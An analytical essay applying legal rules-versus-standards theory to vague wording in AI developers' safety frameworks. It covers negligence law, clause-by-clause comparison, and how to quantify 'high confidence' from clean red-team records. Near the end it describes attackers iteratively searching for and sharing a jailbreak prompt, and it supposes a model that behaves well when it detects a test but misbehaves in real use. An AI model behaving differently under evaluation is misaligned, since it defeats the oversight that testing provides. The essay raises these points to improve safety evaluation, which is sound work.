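# Rules versus standards theory applied to vague AI safety commitments

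## What rules and standards are, and where AI safety commitments fit

A legislature that wants people to drive more slowly on expressways can ban driving faster than 55 miles per hour, or it can ban driving at an "excessive speed". The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) used this pair in *Rules Versus Standards* to define two forms of legal command. The speed limit is a rule because the legislature settles its content before anyone drives, and a court later only has to find how fast the car was going. The ban on excessive speed is a standard because a court decides what speed was excessive in a particular case after the driver has acted. Lawyers call deciding the content before the conduct ex ante and deciding it afterwards ex post.

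AI developers publish safety policies that contain both rules and standards. A company may promise to test a model once its training passes a stated amount of computation, which is a rule, and also promise "appropriate safeguards", which is a standard. Anyone who drafts or litigates such a promise has to ask who decides what the vague words mean, when, and at whose expense. Legal theorists have asked the same questions about statutes for about fifty years.

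### How the two forms mix

Few commands are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, places them on a spectrum and shows how they can move along it. If courts occasionally excuse a speeding driver who was taking a sick friend to the hospital, the speed limit is still a rule, though an impure one. But if they excuse speeding often and unpredictably, then even though the posted limit hasn't changed, drivers can no longer tell what the law permits, and the limit has moved toward being a standard.

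Standards usually become more rule-like through precedent. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court finds that an apartment without heat fails the test. If later courts consider the question afresh and agree, the law remains a standard that judges happen to apply consistently. But once a later court relies on the first decision as settling that no apartment without heat is habitable, the standard contains a small rule about heating. Other commands fall between rules and standards from the start. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, which Korobkin discusses, the court listed six characteristics that help decide whether a contract clause excusing negligence violates public policy. People can see from the list which characteristics count, but not how much weight each one carries.

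A law's wording is a poor guide to whether it works as a rule or a standard. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, asks how much of a law's content people can actually know before they act. A law that bans the release of "hazardous substances" without listing any looks like a standard. But if everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a factory manager can read the study to learn what is banned, and the law works almost as a rule.

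Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, gives examples from civil procedure of provisions that look like rules but work like standards, or the reverse. An American court can hear certain claims against an out-of-state defendant if the claim relates closely enough to the defendant's acts toward the state and those acts amount to "purposeful availment" of the state's benefits. This test is structured like a rule, with two conditions and a result, but Clermont considers it about as subjective as legal provisions get. Conversely, a federal judge should let a party amend its pleadings "when justice so requires". Judges routinely allow prompt amendments early in a lawsuit, so this very open wording operates as a rule.

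Clermont counts such cases against the timing definition. He would instead distinguish commands made of yes-or-no conditions from commands that call for a judgement of degree. He is right that timing is also a matter of degree, and Kaplow accepts this. But timing is the more useful distinction for a safety commitment. The vagueness of a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" matters to a litigant mainly because somebody will have to decide what it requires after the harm has happened, and the developer had to act before knowing what they would decide.

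### Timing and complexity

A rule can be as detailed as a standard. Kaplow's 1997 entry treats how finely a command distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, which he calls its precision, as a separate choice from whether the lawmaker or the court does the distinguishing. His 1992 article illustrates this with a thought experiment, which Clermont quotes. If a lawmaker wrote down the outcome a standard would produce in every possible case and enacted the whole list, the list would be a rule with the same content and level of detail as the standard, differing only in that the outcomes were decided in advance.

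Rules can be more complex than standards. Tax codes are rules, and they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax would be appropriate. Standards can also be simple in practice. In an ordinary negligence suit over a modest sum, the parties do not commission numerous expert studies and the court does not weigh every conceivable factor.

A complicated subject calls for more detailed terms, but it justifies a standard only if the detail is unavailable in advance or takes more effort to work out then than later. This weakens one natural defence of open wording in AI policies, that the subject is too complicated for fixed terms.

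Fixed terms characteristically fail to match a rule's purpose exactly, which legal theorists illustrate with a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (2016) supposes that the sign's only purpose is to protect picnickers from noise. Read literally, the sign might stop the town from putting up a statue of a car, which makes no noise. The rule is then overinclusive, because it forbids conduct that its purpose would allow. The sign might also permit a giant public bongo drum on wheels, which would make the rule underinclusive, because it allows conduct that its purpose would forbid. Adding detail narrows both gaps but doesn't close them. A ban on "unreasonable noise" would in principle fit the purpose better, but the drummer would have to guess how a court would apply it.

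### Origins of the theory, and a doubt about it

The economic study of rules and standards began with Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Colin Diver examined the precision of administrative rules in 1983. Kaplow, who credits both works with several of his points about cost and behaviour, then identified timing as what distinguishes a rule from a standard. This tradition treats a standard as a kind of delegation. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner says that a legislature that enacts a standard gives a court the authority to decide, after an action, whether to penalise it. The lawmaker should delegate when doing so lowers the total cost of making the law, learning it, applying it and living with the resulting conduct.

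Not everyone thinks rules and standards have stable merits to compare. Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, suspected that much legal argument does little more than recite "canned" points for and against each. These points are easy to reverse, since a clear line that helps a conscientious person comply equally helps someone else find the loophole.

American criminal sentencing, the subject of the 2016 essay, gives the doubt some support. In the early 1970s federal judges chose sentences within very wide ranges, and Judge Marvin Frankel attacked the system as lawless because similar offenders received widely different terms. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission, which wrote detailed guidelines. Critics then complained of too much uniformity. Whether a sentencing rule treats people alike depends on what one compares. Five years for every bank robber is uniform by offence,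 but uneven if it matters who carried a gun or hurt someone. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, judges departed from them more often while racial disparities shrank, so disparity rose by one measure and fell by another. The essay argues that the debate over the virtues and vices of rules and standards is circular, and that the two tend to converge in practice. On this view, the choice between them mainly changes who holds discretion.

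Kaplow replies by defining rules and standards by how they work. In his 1992 account, a law is rule-like if it makes disputes easier to resolve and outcomes easier to predict. A speed limit with many unexpected exceptions does not contradict the theory, because it is no longer much of a rule. This answers the point about convergence, but partly by stipulation, because it makes predictability part of the definition of a rule instead of a benefit that rules turn out to have. It does not answer the other objection, that predictability may be good for one party and bad for another. The theory therefore cannot show that precise safety commitments are better than vague ones in general. It is still useful for examining whether a particular phrase let anyone predict anything, and who had discretion where it did not.

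### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It also describes how the developer will test for those abilities and what protections it will have in place before releasing the model or training a stronger one.

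In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a fairly precise commitment to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities during training "after every 4x jump in effective compute". Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Once Anthropic has a way to measure it, anyone with access to the records can check whether the tests took place on time. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a much more open-ended commitment. Before OpenAI deploys a system that reaches its "High" level of capability, the system must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm", but that phrase doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient.

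Anthropic's term also has the usual fault of a rule. A fourfold jump in computation may produce a model with no new dangerous ability, in which case the test is wasted effort. More worryingly, a model can become more dangerous with hardly any extra computation, through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or better software tools around it. The 2023 policy addressed this underinclusiveness by adding a second rule, which required an evaluation every three months. A standard, such as a promise to test again "whenever appropriate", would have covered more cases but been much harder to check.

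### The negligence case in which a framework appears

Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer. In the United States, the most likely legal ground is negligence, the part of the common law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The family would have to prove four elements. The first is duty, a legal obligation to take care toward people in the patient's position. The judge decides whether one exists. The second is breach, meaning that the developer took less than reasonable care. The third is causation, meaning that the breach led to the death, and closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible even though criminals carried out the attack. The fourth is harm, which is clear here but can be hard to establish when the loss is purely financial, because negligence law protects people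 much better against injury and property damage.

The wording of a safety framework matters most in deciding breach. The standard of care, the level of care the defendant had to meet, is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. The factfinder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) decides both what happened and whether it was reasonable. Korobkin classes this "reasonable person" test as close to a pure standard. It doesn't specify any fact that automatically makes a defendant negligent or clears one, or even which facts are evidence either way.

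In such a case, a developer's framework is normally evidence of what reasonable care required, not the standard of care itself. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle in a store, and the trial judge told the jury that the company's safety rules were evidence of the care it recognised as ordinary. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial because jurors have to apply an objective test, and a company's rules may require more than ordinary care for reasons unrelated to the law. Treating every ambitious internal rule as a legal minimum would also give companies a reason to write modest ones. The jury could still hear about the rules and give them some weight.

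Keeping to a framework does not guarantee a defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather reports, although the trade had no general custom of carrying one. If an entire trade's customs cannot settle what is reasonable, one company's policy can hardly do so. Under ordinary negligence law, the factfinder can therefore decide whether a developer was careful without being bound by whether it kept its commitment. Statutes may change this by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks.

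The jury therefore considers an open-ended commitment as part of a test that is also open-ended. Asking whether safeguards were "appropriate" is nearly the same as asking whether the developer took reasonable care, so the phrase may add little to the question the jury already had to answer.

### The author of the command

In the classic theory, a lawmaker chooses between a rule and a standard, and other people must obey it. Ehrlich and Posner, Diver, and Kaplow could ask which form serves the public best because a legislature or agency is at least supposed to want that. With a safety framework, the party bound by the commitment also writes it and can usually rewrite it.

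Chiang (2025), in *Private Rules and Standards*, examines how the theory changes when private parties do the drafting, as in contracts, wills and patents. In his account, self-interested drafters like rules they can slant in their favour, but they hold back because rules cost more to draft and courts are likely to resist slanted ones. Courts would often prefer to replace a slanted rule with a standard and reach the just result, but standards take more work to apply, so courts end up enforcing some slanted rules.

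The model applies only partly to safety frameworks. The other party to a contract can object to a clause before signing, whereas a developer can publish a framework on its own. A court in a negligence case also does not need to set aside a commitment slanted in the developer's favour, because the commitment never controlled the outcome. A developer that sets itself an easy threshold therefore gains favourable evidence but not immunity. Self-interest may also favour open wording more here than in Chiang's cases, because until somebody sues, the developer's own staff largely decide what "sufficiently" means.

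In the classic theory, a competent legislature's choice of a standard is some evidence that settling the matter in advance would not have been worthwhile for the public. We therefore can't infer the same from a developer's promise of "appropriate safeguards", which may have been left vague for that reason or because the company wanted flexibility.

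## Finding which parts of a commitment are fixed and which are open

A safety commitment is usually part rule and part standard, so calling the whole sentence precise or vague doesn't tell a reader much. It is more useful to split the sentence into six parts and look at each one separately:

- the trigger, which is the condition that sets the commitment off
- the response, which is what the developer must then do
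- the proof required, meaning the evidence the developer needs before it can conclude that it has done enough
- the decision-maker, who judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response is adequate
- the deadline
- the exit clause, which releases the developer in certain circumstances, for example if a competitor has released a similar model without safeguards

Each part of a commitment is fixed, open or silent. A part is fixed if a reader could have worked out its content before the developer acted, open if its wording leaves someone to settle the content later, and silent if the text doesn't address it. Silent parts are easy to overlook, and they can matter more than open ones because the parties can at least argue about the wording of an open part.

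The first step is to find the right version of the framework, which is normally the one in force when the developer acted. Frameworks change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the last of these, version 3.4, as current in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has lasted longer, but OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. A developer may also have more than one framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements.

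Some sentences in these documents are not commitments. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* opens by saying it outlines how Meta "manages and prepares for" dangerous capabilities in three areas. That sentence describes the document and doesn't promise anything. Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintaining a public roadmap of safety goals, but not to reaching those goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

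Before marking a word as open, it also helps to check whether the document defines it. A footnote in OpenAI's framework, for example, defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A commitment that includes a number can still be partly open. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether its models could "fully substitute" for its research staff at competitive costs, "within a factor of 5". The number fixes the cost comparison, but people can still disagree about what counts as full substitution.

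### Vagueness, ambiguity, discretion and deferral

Open wording comes in several kinds, which call for different arguments. A word is vague if it has unclear borderline cases. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that guides a student through every step of producing a known pathogen clearly qualifies, while one that only explains textbook terms clearly does not. Informed people could disagree about many models in between, and reading the phrase more closely wouldn't settle their disagreement.

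Wording is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that readers pointed out this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These are quite different. Suppose that effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. Two years of progress would then be 81-fold growth (9 × 9), and doubling researchers' productivity might not come near that in one year. Version 3.1 adopted the first reading.

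A good test for ambiguity is to write out both readings in full and look for a case that satisfies only one of them. If there is one, earlier drafts and change logs may show which reading the developer intended, but they are much less likely to make a vague word precise. Anthropic's corrected threshold, for example, still depends on whether it is "plausible" that the faster progress is "substantially attributable" to automation, and both terms are vague.

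Fixed terms can be ambiguous too. A time limit, for example, needs a clear starting point as well as a length. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. It later called the definition of the interval ambiguous, and clarified it while extending the interval to six months.

A commitment that grants discretion specifies whose judgement counts. Anthropic promises an outside review of any risk report that covers its most capable models and is "significantly redacted". The policy first defines this as leaving out information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, a standard that an outsider could apply. But it then says a report counts as significantly redacted if it meets that description "in the judgment of" certain officers or governing bodies. If their judgement is decisive, a critic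 has to challenge how they reached it, and can't simply argue that the redactions were significant.

That clause is also ambiguous. It provides that a report qualifies if one of the named decision-makers thinks so, but not that it qualifies *only* then. One could argue that the original definition still applies when none of them thinks the report qualifies. The common phrase "as appropriate" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean appropriate by a test that others may apply or in the developer's own opinion. Readers often can't tell which from the words alone.

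Deferral leaves the content to a later document. OpenAI, for instance, promises to halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until it has "specified" suitable safeguards. If the developer writes the later document before the conduct in question, the deferred part may become a rule in time to guide that conduct. Otherwise, somebody will have to settle the content afterwards, as with any standard. If a commitment refers to an existing document, the reader can check it, but that document may not fix the content either. OpenAI's safeguards for High models refer to an appendix whose title describes the safeguards as "illustrative", so the examples there are not necessarily requirements.

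### Five clauses compared

The table applies these distinctions to clauses from four developers. The Google and xAI entries follow Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Google clause comes from the framework in force in February 2026, and the xAI clause from an August 2025 version. "Silent" means that the clause itself does not address the point, though another part of the framework may.

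| Clause | Fixed | Open | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards for "High" models | Deadline: "before they are deployed"; decision-maker: OpenAI's leadership | Trigger (biology): "meaningful counterfactual assistance"; response: "sufficiently minimize" | Proof: how confident OpenAI must be |
| Anthropic: analysis of a riskier internal model | Response: "publish an analysis"; deadline: "within 30 days" of a determination | Trigger: risks that "significantly exceed" those already analysed | Deadline for making the determination |
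| Anthropic: delay when ahead of competitors | None | Trigger: "clear evidence" of a lead; response: delay "as needed"; proof: "a strong argument"; exit: "no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Deadline |
| Google: evaluation of model updates | Response: conduct evaluations | Trigger: "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Proof: whether Google must publish the results |
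| xAI: limit on dishonest models | Trigger: lying more than half the time on a named test; response: no deployment | None | Trigger: whether the limit covers coding models |

OpenAI's clause shows why the table needs a separate column for what a commitment leaves unstated. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. Two people could agree on how much risk counts as "sufficiently" small and still disagree about whether the developer needs to be 60% or 99% sure of having achieved it.

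Anthropic's clause about internal models has an open trigger and a fixed response. Once the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from that determination, not from when the model became riskier, so the company could take three months to decide and still meet the deadline. Someone investigating a possible breach should therefore find out when staff first had the relevant results, as well as when the company formally reached its conclusion.

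An earlier change to Anthropic's policy produced the reverse combination, a fixed trigger with an open response. In October 2024 the company kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for testing but loosened the instructions for the tests. The old policy had specified, for example, that Anthropic should use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test doesn't underestimate them. The new one required Anthropic to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated, which is a reasonable argument for an open response. But under an open response, a company can test on time and still face a dispute about whether it tested hard enough.

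### Diver's three tests of wording

Diver's 1983 article on administrative rules offers three tests of whether a clause is well worded, which sorting it doesn't show. Transparency is whether the words have a clear meaning that their audience shares. Accessibility is whether people can apply them to actual cases without too much effort. Congruence is whether following them produces the conduct the author wanted.

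Diver illustrated the tests with three ways of keeping unfit pilots out of commercial aircraft. A ban on flying after the age of 60 is transparent and accessible, but it excludes some healthy pilots and misses some younger ones who are ill. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk fits the purpose much better, but pilots have to guess whom it covers. Detailed medical tables could use exact terms and fit the purpose fairly well, but they would take a lot of work to apply.

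Google's promise to evaluate updates with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" scores poorly on transparency because AI developers have no settled understanding of a "material" increase in performance, as securities lawyers do of "material" information. Accessibility depends on who is applying the clause. Google can compare two models on many tests at modest cost, but outsiders may not know which model a product uses.

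The clause does best on congruence, because it can cover dangerous changes that a trigger based only on training compute would miss. It is somewhat overinclusive, because a model could improve a great deal at translating poetry without becoming any more dangerous. But an unnecessary evaluation is much less serious than a missed dangerous change, so some overinclusiveness is probably worth accepting. The clause is weaker on transparency, because a developer under commercial pressure can decide that an inconvenient increase was not "material".

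### The Deep Think dispute

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thought this kind of increase called for new evaluations and asked Google whether it had published any.

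According to Gallagher's account for the watchdog, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the watchdog followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its testing. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, giving users access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

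The new score was 2.7 times the old one, so this was not a borderline case of a "material" increase. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Deep Think uses more computation on each question than the ordinary model, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. But Google did not argue, in its reported answers, that the increase was too small.

Google's first answer instead depends on what "model update", the term in Gallagher's paraphrase of the commitment, means and on whether the underlying model changed. The term could cover only changes to the underlying model, or also changes in how a product uses it. On the narrower reading, Deep Think's score was irrelevant if the underlying model was the same. The broader reading fits the commitment's purpose better, because software around a model can also make it more dangerous. If the watchdog is right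 that Google had changed the underlying model, the trigger was met on either reading. The timing of Gemini 3.1 Pro makes such a change plausible, but it is circumstantial evidence.

The second answer matters more for deciding whether Google broke its promise. If Google carried out suitable evaluations before the release, it did what the clause required even if the trigger had been met. The watchdog could still complain that Google didn't publish the results, but in the words it quoted, Google promised only to carry out evaluations. These facts don't prove that Google broke the commitment, though they give much stronger support to the claim that outsiders couldn't check whether it had. To prove a breach, a plaintiff would need the records showing which model was running and when Google tested it.

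### What a study of twelve frameworks found

Open wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs the whole process. For each developer on each criterion, the paper gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

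Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 51%. Each of those practices already appears in at least one company's framework, which is useful evidence against the claim that developers can't yet promise anything more specific. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all without undue burden.

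The study found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. The study classes these phrases as discretionary language, but their effects differ. A company that "may consider" a pause hasn't promised to pause in any circumstances, while one that will pause "as appropriate" has arguably accepted a standard that others could apply. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

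Developers also tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain. However, it prevents outsiders from judging whether the planned response is adequate until the risk has already appeared. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account.

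The researchers acknowledge three limits on these percentages: written commitments may not reflect actual practice, the study assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. A low score can also reflect something other than vagueness, since a precisely worded framework could still lose points for lacking an internal audit. The benchmark comes largely from earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so a reader who disagrees with its model of good risk management should give the totals less weight. The findings about particular phrases depend less on that model.

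Several of the frameworks have changed since the study. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Meta published a framework the same month, which its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as significantly updated and more rigorous.

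Anthropic, which had the highest score, rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy listed specific controls for future models. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid", so the new policy instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about safety. It is unclear how the new policy would score, because it also introduced regular public risk reports, some of which outsiders must review. But the change moves the content of the safeguards further toward a standard, and more now depends on what counts as "a strong argument".

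## Turning "high confidence" into a claim that can be checked

Safety commitments often depend on how sure the developer is. The plainest version is a promise not to release a model without "high confidence" that it is safe, but other wording can have the same effect. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which doesn't contain the phrase "high confidence", calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and some of its promises apply where "we can be confident" that competitors are taking similar care. In August 2026, OpenAI said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training, meaning evidence that a model acts as its developers intend, but didn't say how much stronger. The next month, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

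People outside the companies have used similar language. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) offers a sample commitment for models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy such a model only if a determined actor would "reliably fail" to get that help from it. The developer would also have to store the model so that terrorists were "highly unlikely" to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

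### What the phrase leaves open

"We have high confidence that the risk is low" doesn't specify how low the risk is or how sure the speaker is. One company might be 99% sure that the chance of a serious misuse this year is below 10%. Another might be 60% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000. Both could use the same sentence, and neither is obviously the safer company.

The second quantity can matter more than the first. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the yearly risk is no more than 1 in 1,000, but thinks the risk is about 10% if that estimate is wrong. The overall risk is then up to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the figure the developer would naturally quote, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the developer is mistaken.

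On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1, after more testing, it said in *Path to Astra* that "we now believe" Astra meets that threshold. The threshold hadn't changed and OpenAI had clearly become more certain, but readers can't tell whether the August wording meant a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

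In August, without waiting for the stronger conclusion, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. This shows why a commitment needs a default as well as a level of confidence. A developer that is 50% sure a model is safe has to stop if it must be highly confident of safety before proceeding, but can carry on if it must be highly confident of danger before stopping.

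Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead of competitors is of the second type. It depends on "clear evidence" of a lead, so it doesn't apply when the company is in doubt. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether it is ahead and will have to use its best judgement.

The phrase may also leave open whose confidence counts and what it is based on. If the engineers who ran the tests are 70% sure and the chief executive is 95% sure, "we have high confidence" could be an honest report of the chief executive's view but misleading about the engineers'. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. That admission is more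 useful to an outsider than a bare statement of confidence because it describes the evidence.

### How people read words of probability

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

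This was an anecdote about one small group, but a colleague of Kent's, Wark, also surveyed how people understood such terms. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Kent's solution was a table that gave each term a numerical range. American intelligence agencies now have an official scale of this kind in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has another. The scales agree roughly about ordinary words but differ at the extremes:

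| Term | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No separate range | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term on the scale | "Almost certainly not": 2–12% | "Almost no chance": 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% |

None of these scales was designed for catastrophes. If "highly unlikely" in the Carnegie commitment covers the same range as ODNI's "very unlikely", a developer could comply while facing a 10% chance that terrorists steal the model. Even ODNI's "almost no chance" would allow 4%. A developer that borrows an official scale therefore needs to add terms for much smaller risks, or use numbers.

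Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it either. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probabilities they thought the IPCC meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, both for terms like "very likely" and for terms like "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range beside the word brought answers closer to the official meaning and helped people distinguish the terms. The pattern was similar across the samples. This is good evidence for putting the number in the sentence rather than in a glossary elsewhere in the framework.

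### Confidence as a separate scale

Official scales often distinguish probability, which is how likely an event is, from confidence, which is how strong the basis for that judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the evidence about coins is excellent. She might also give a coup a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because she knows little about the country.

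ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the amount and quality of the sources. To avoid confusion, it forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is very unlikely" would break this rule. ODNI gives percentages for degrees of likelihood but not for confidence levels. According to a paper from National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies use the levels inconsistently because ODNI's directive doesn't define them.

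The IPCC changed what it meant by "high confidence" from one assessment report to the next. For the 2007 report, it defined the term as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In 2010, it replaced this definition with a qualitative scale for the next report, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree, and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

A developer that writes "high confidence" could mean a high probability or good evidence. If it means a probability, 80% is a reasonable reading, but 80% confidence that a catastrophe won't happen is very poor assurance. If it means good evidence, the developer still has to state what the evidence shows, because there can be excellent evidence that a risk is high.

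### What a clean test record can prove

For some claims, there is a simple way to connect a risk level to the evidence for it. Suppose that testers try 100 times to get forbidden help from a model and its safeguards stop them every time. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5%:

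(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%. A higher rate would produce 100 clean attempts less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 3% also depends on what one believed before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%. But someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible would put it at about 95%.

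The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 clean trials. For 1 in a million, it needs about three million. For the 1 in 1,000 claim, raising the certainty from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials needed to about 4,600, and allowing a single failure at 95% certainty increases it to about 4,700.

The developer should also report every batch of tests. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 trials has about a 5% chance of producing no failures. A company that ran 14 such batches and published only the best would have a slightly better than even chance of reporting no failures.

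A rate also needs a unit, because a low rate per attempt can still mean several failures a year. At one failure per 1,000 attempts, about ten of every 10,000 serious attempts will succeed, and people may make that many in a year. Potential victims care about the chance of harm over a period, which depends on how many people try and what they can do with the model's help.

### Why real trials are rarely independent

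The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Attackers undermine both assumptions. If testers write 3,000 prompts by rewording the same ten attacks, they may learn little more than they would from ten trials, and the upper bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

Even from 3,000 truly random prompts, we would learn little about how the safeguards hold up against an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately. Suppose one prompt in a million defeats the safeguards. A random test of that size will almost certainly miss such prompts, but an attacker can search for one, learning from each refusal. Once he finds one, he can reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate is then close to 100% for people who know the prompt, even though it is still one in a million for random prompts.

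One solution is to count attackers instead of prompts. A developer could hire 20 skilled teams, give each of them 100 hours, and record whether any of them defeats the safeguards. If all 20 fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next comparable team succeeds is about 14%. That figure is far less impressive than one based on thousands of prompts, but it comes much closer to measuring whether attackers "reliably fail", in Carnegie's phrase. It applies to real attackers only if they are no more skilled or patient than the hired teams, and if the teams did not all overlook the same weakness.

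As a related goal, Anthropic plans to improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards until it finds more ways around them than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Someone with both sets of results could check whether Anthropic had met this goal without needing a failure rate, though meeting it wouldn't establish how safe the model is.

Test results can also mislead if a model recognises tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and misbehaves in 2% of its real tasks. Three million clean trials would not reveal this, because they would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. In its policy, Anthropic declines to make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers", or technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

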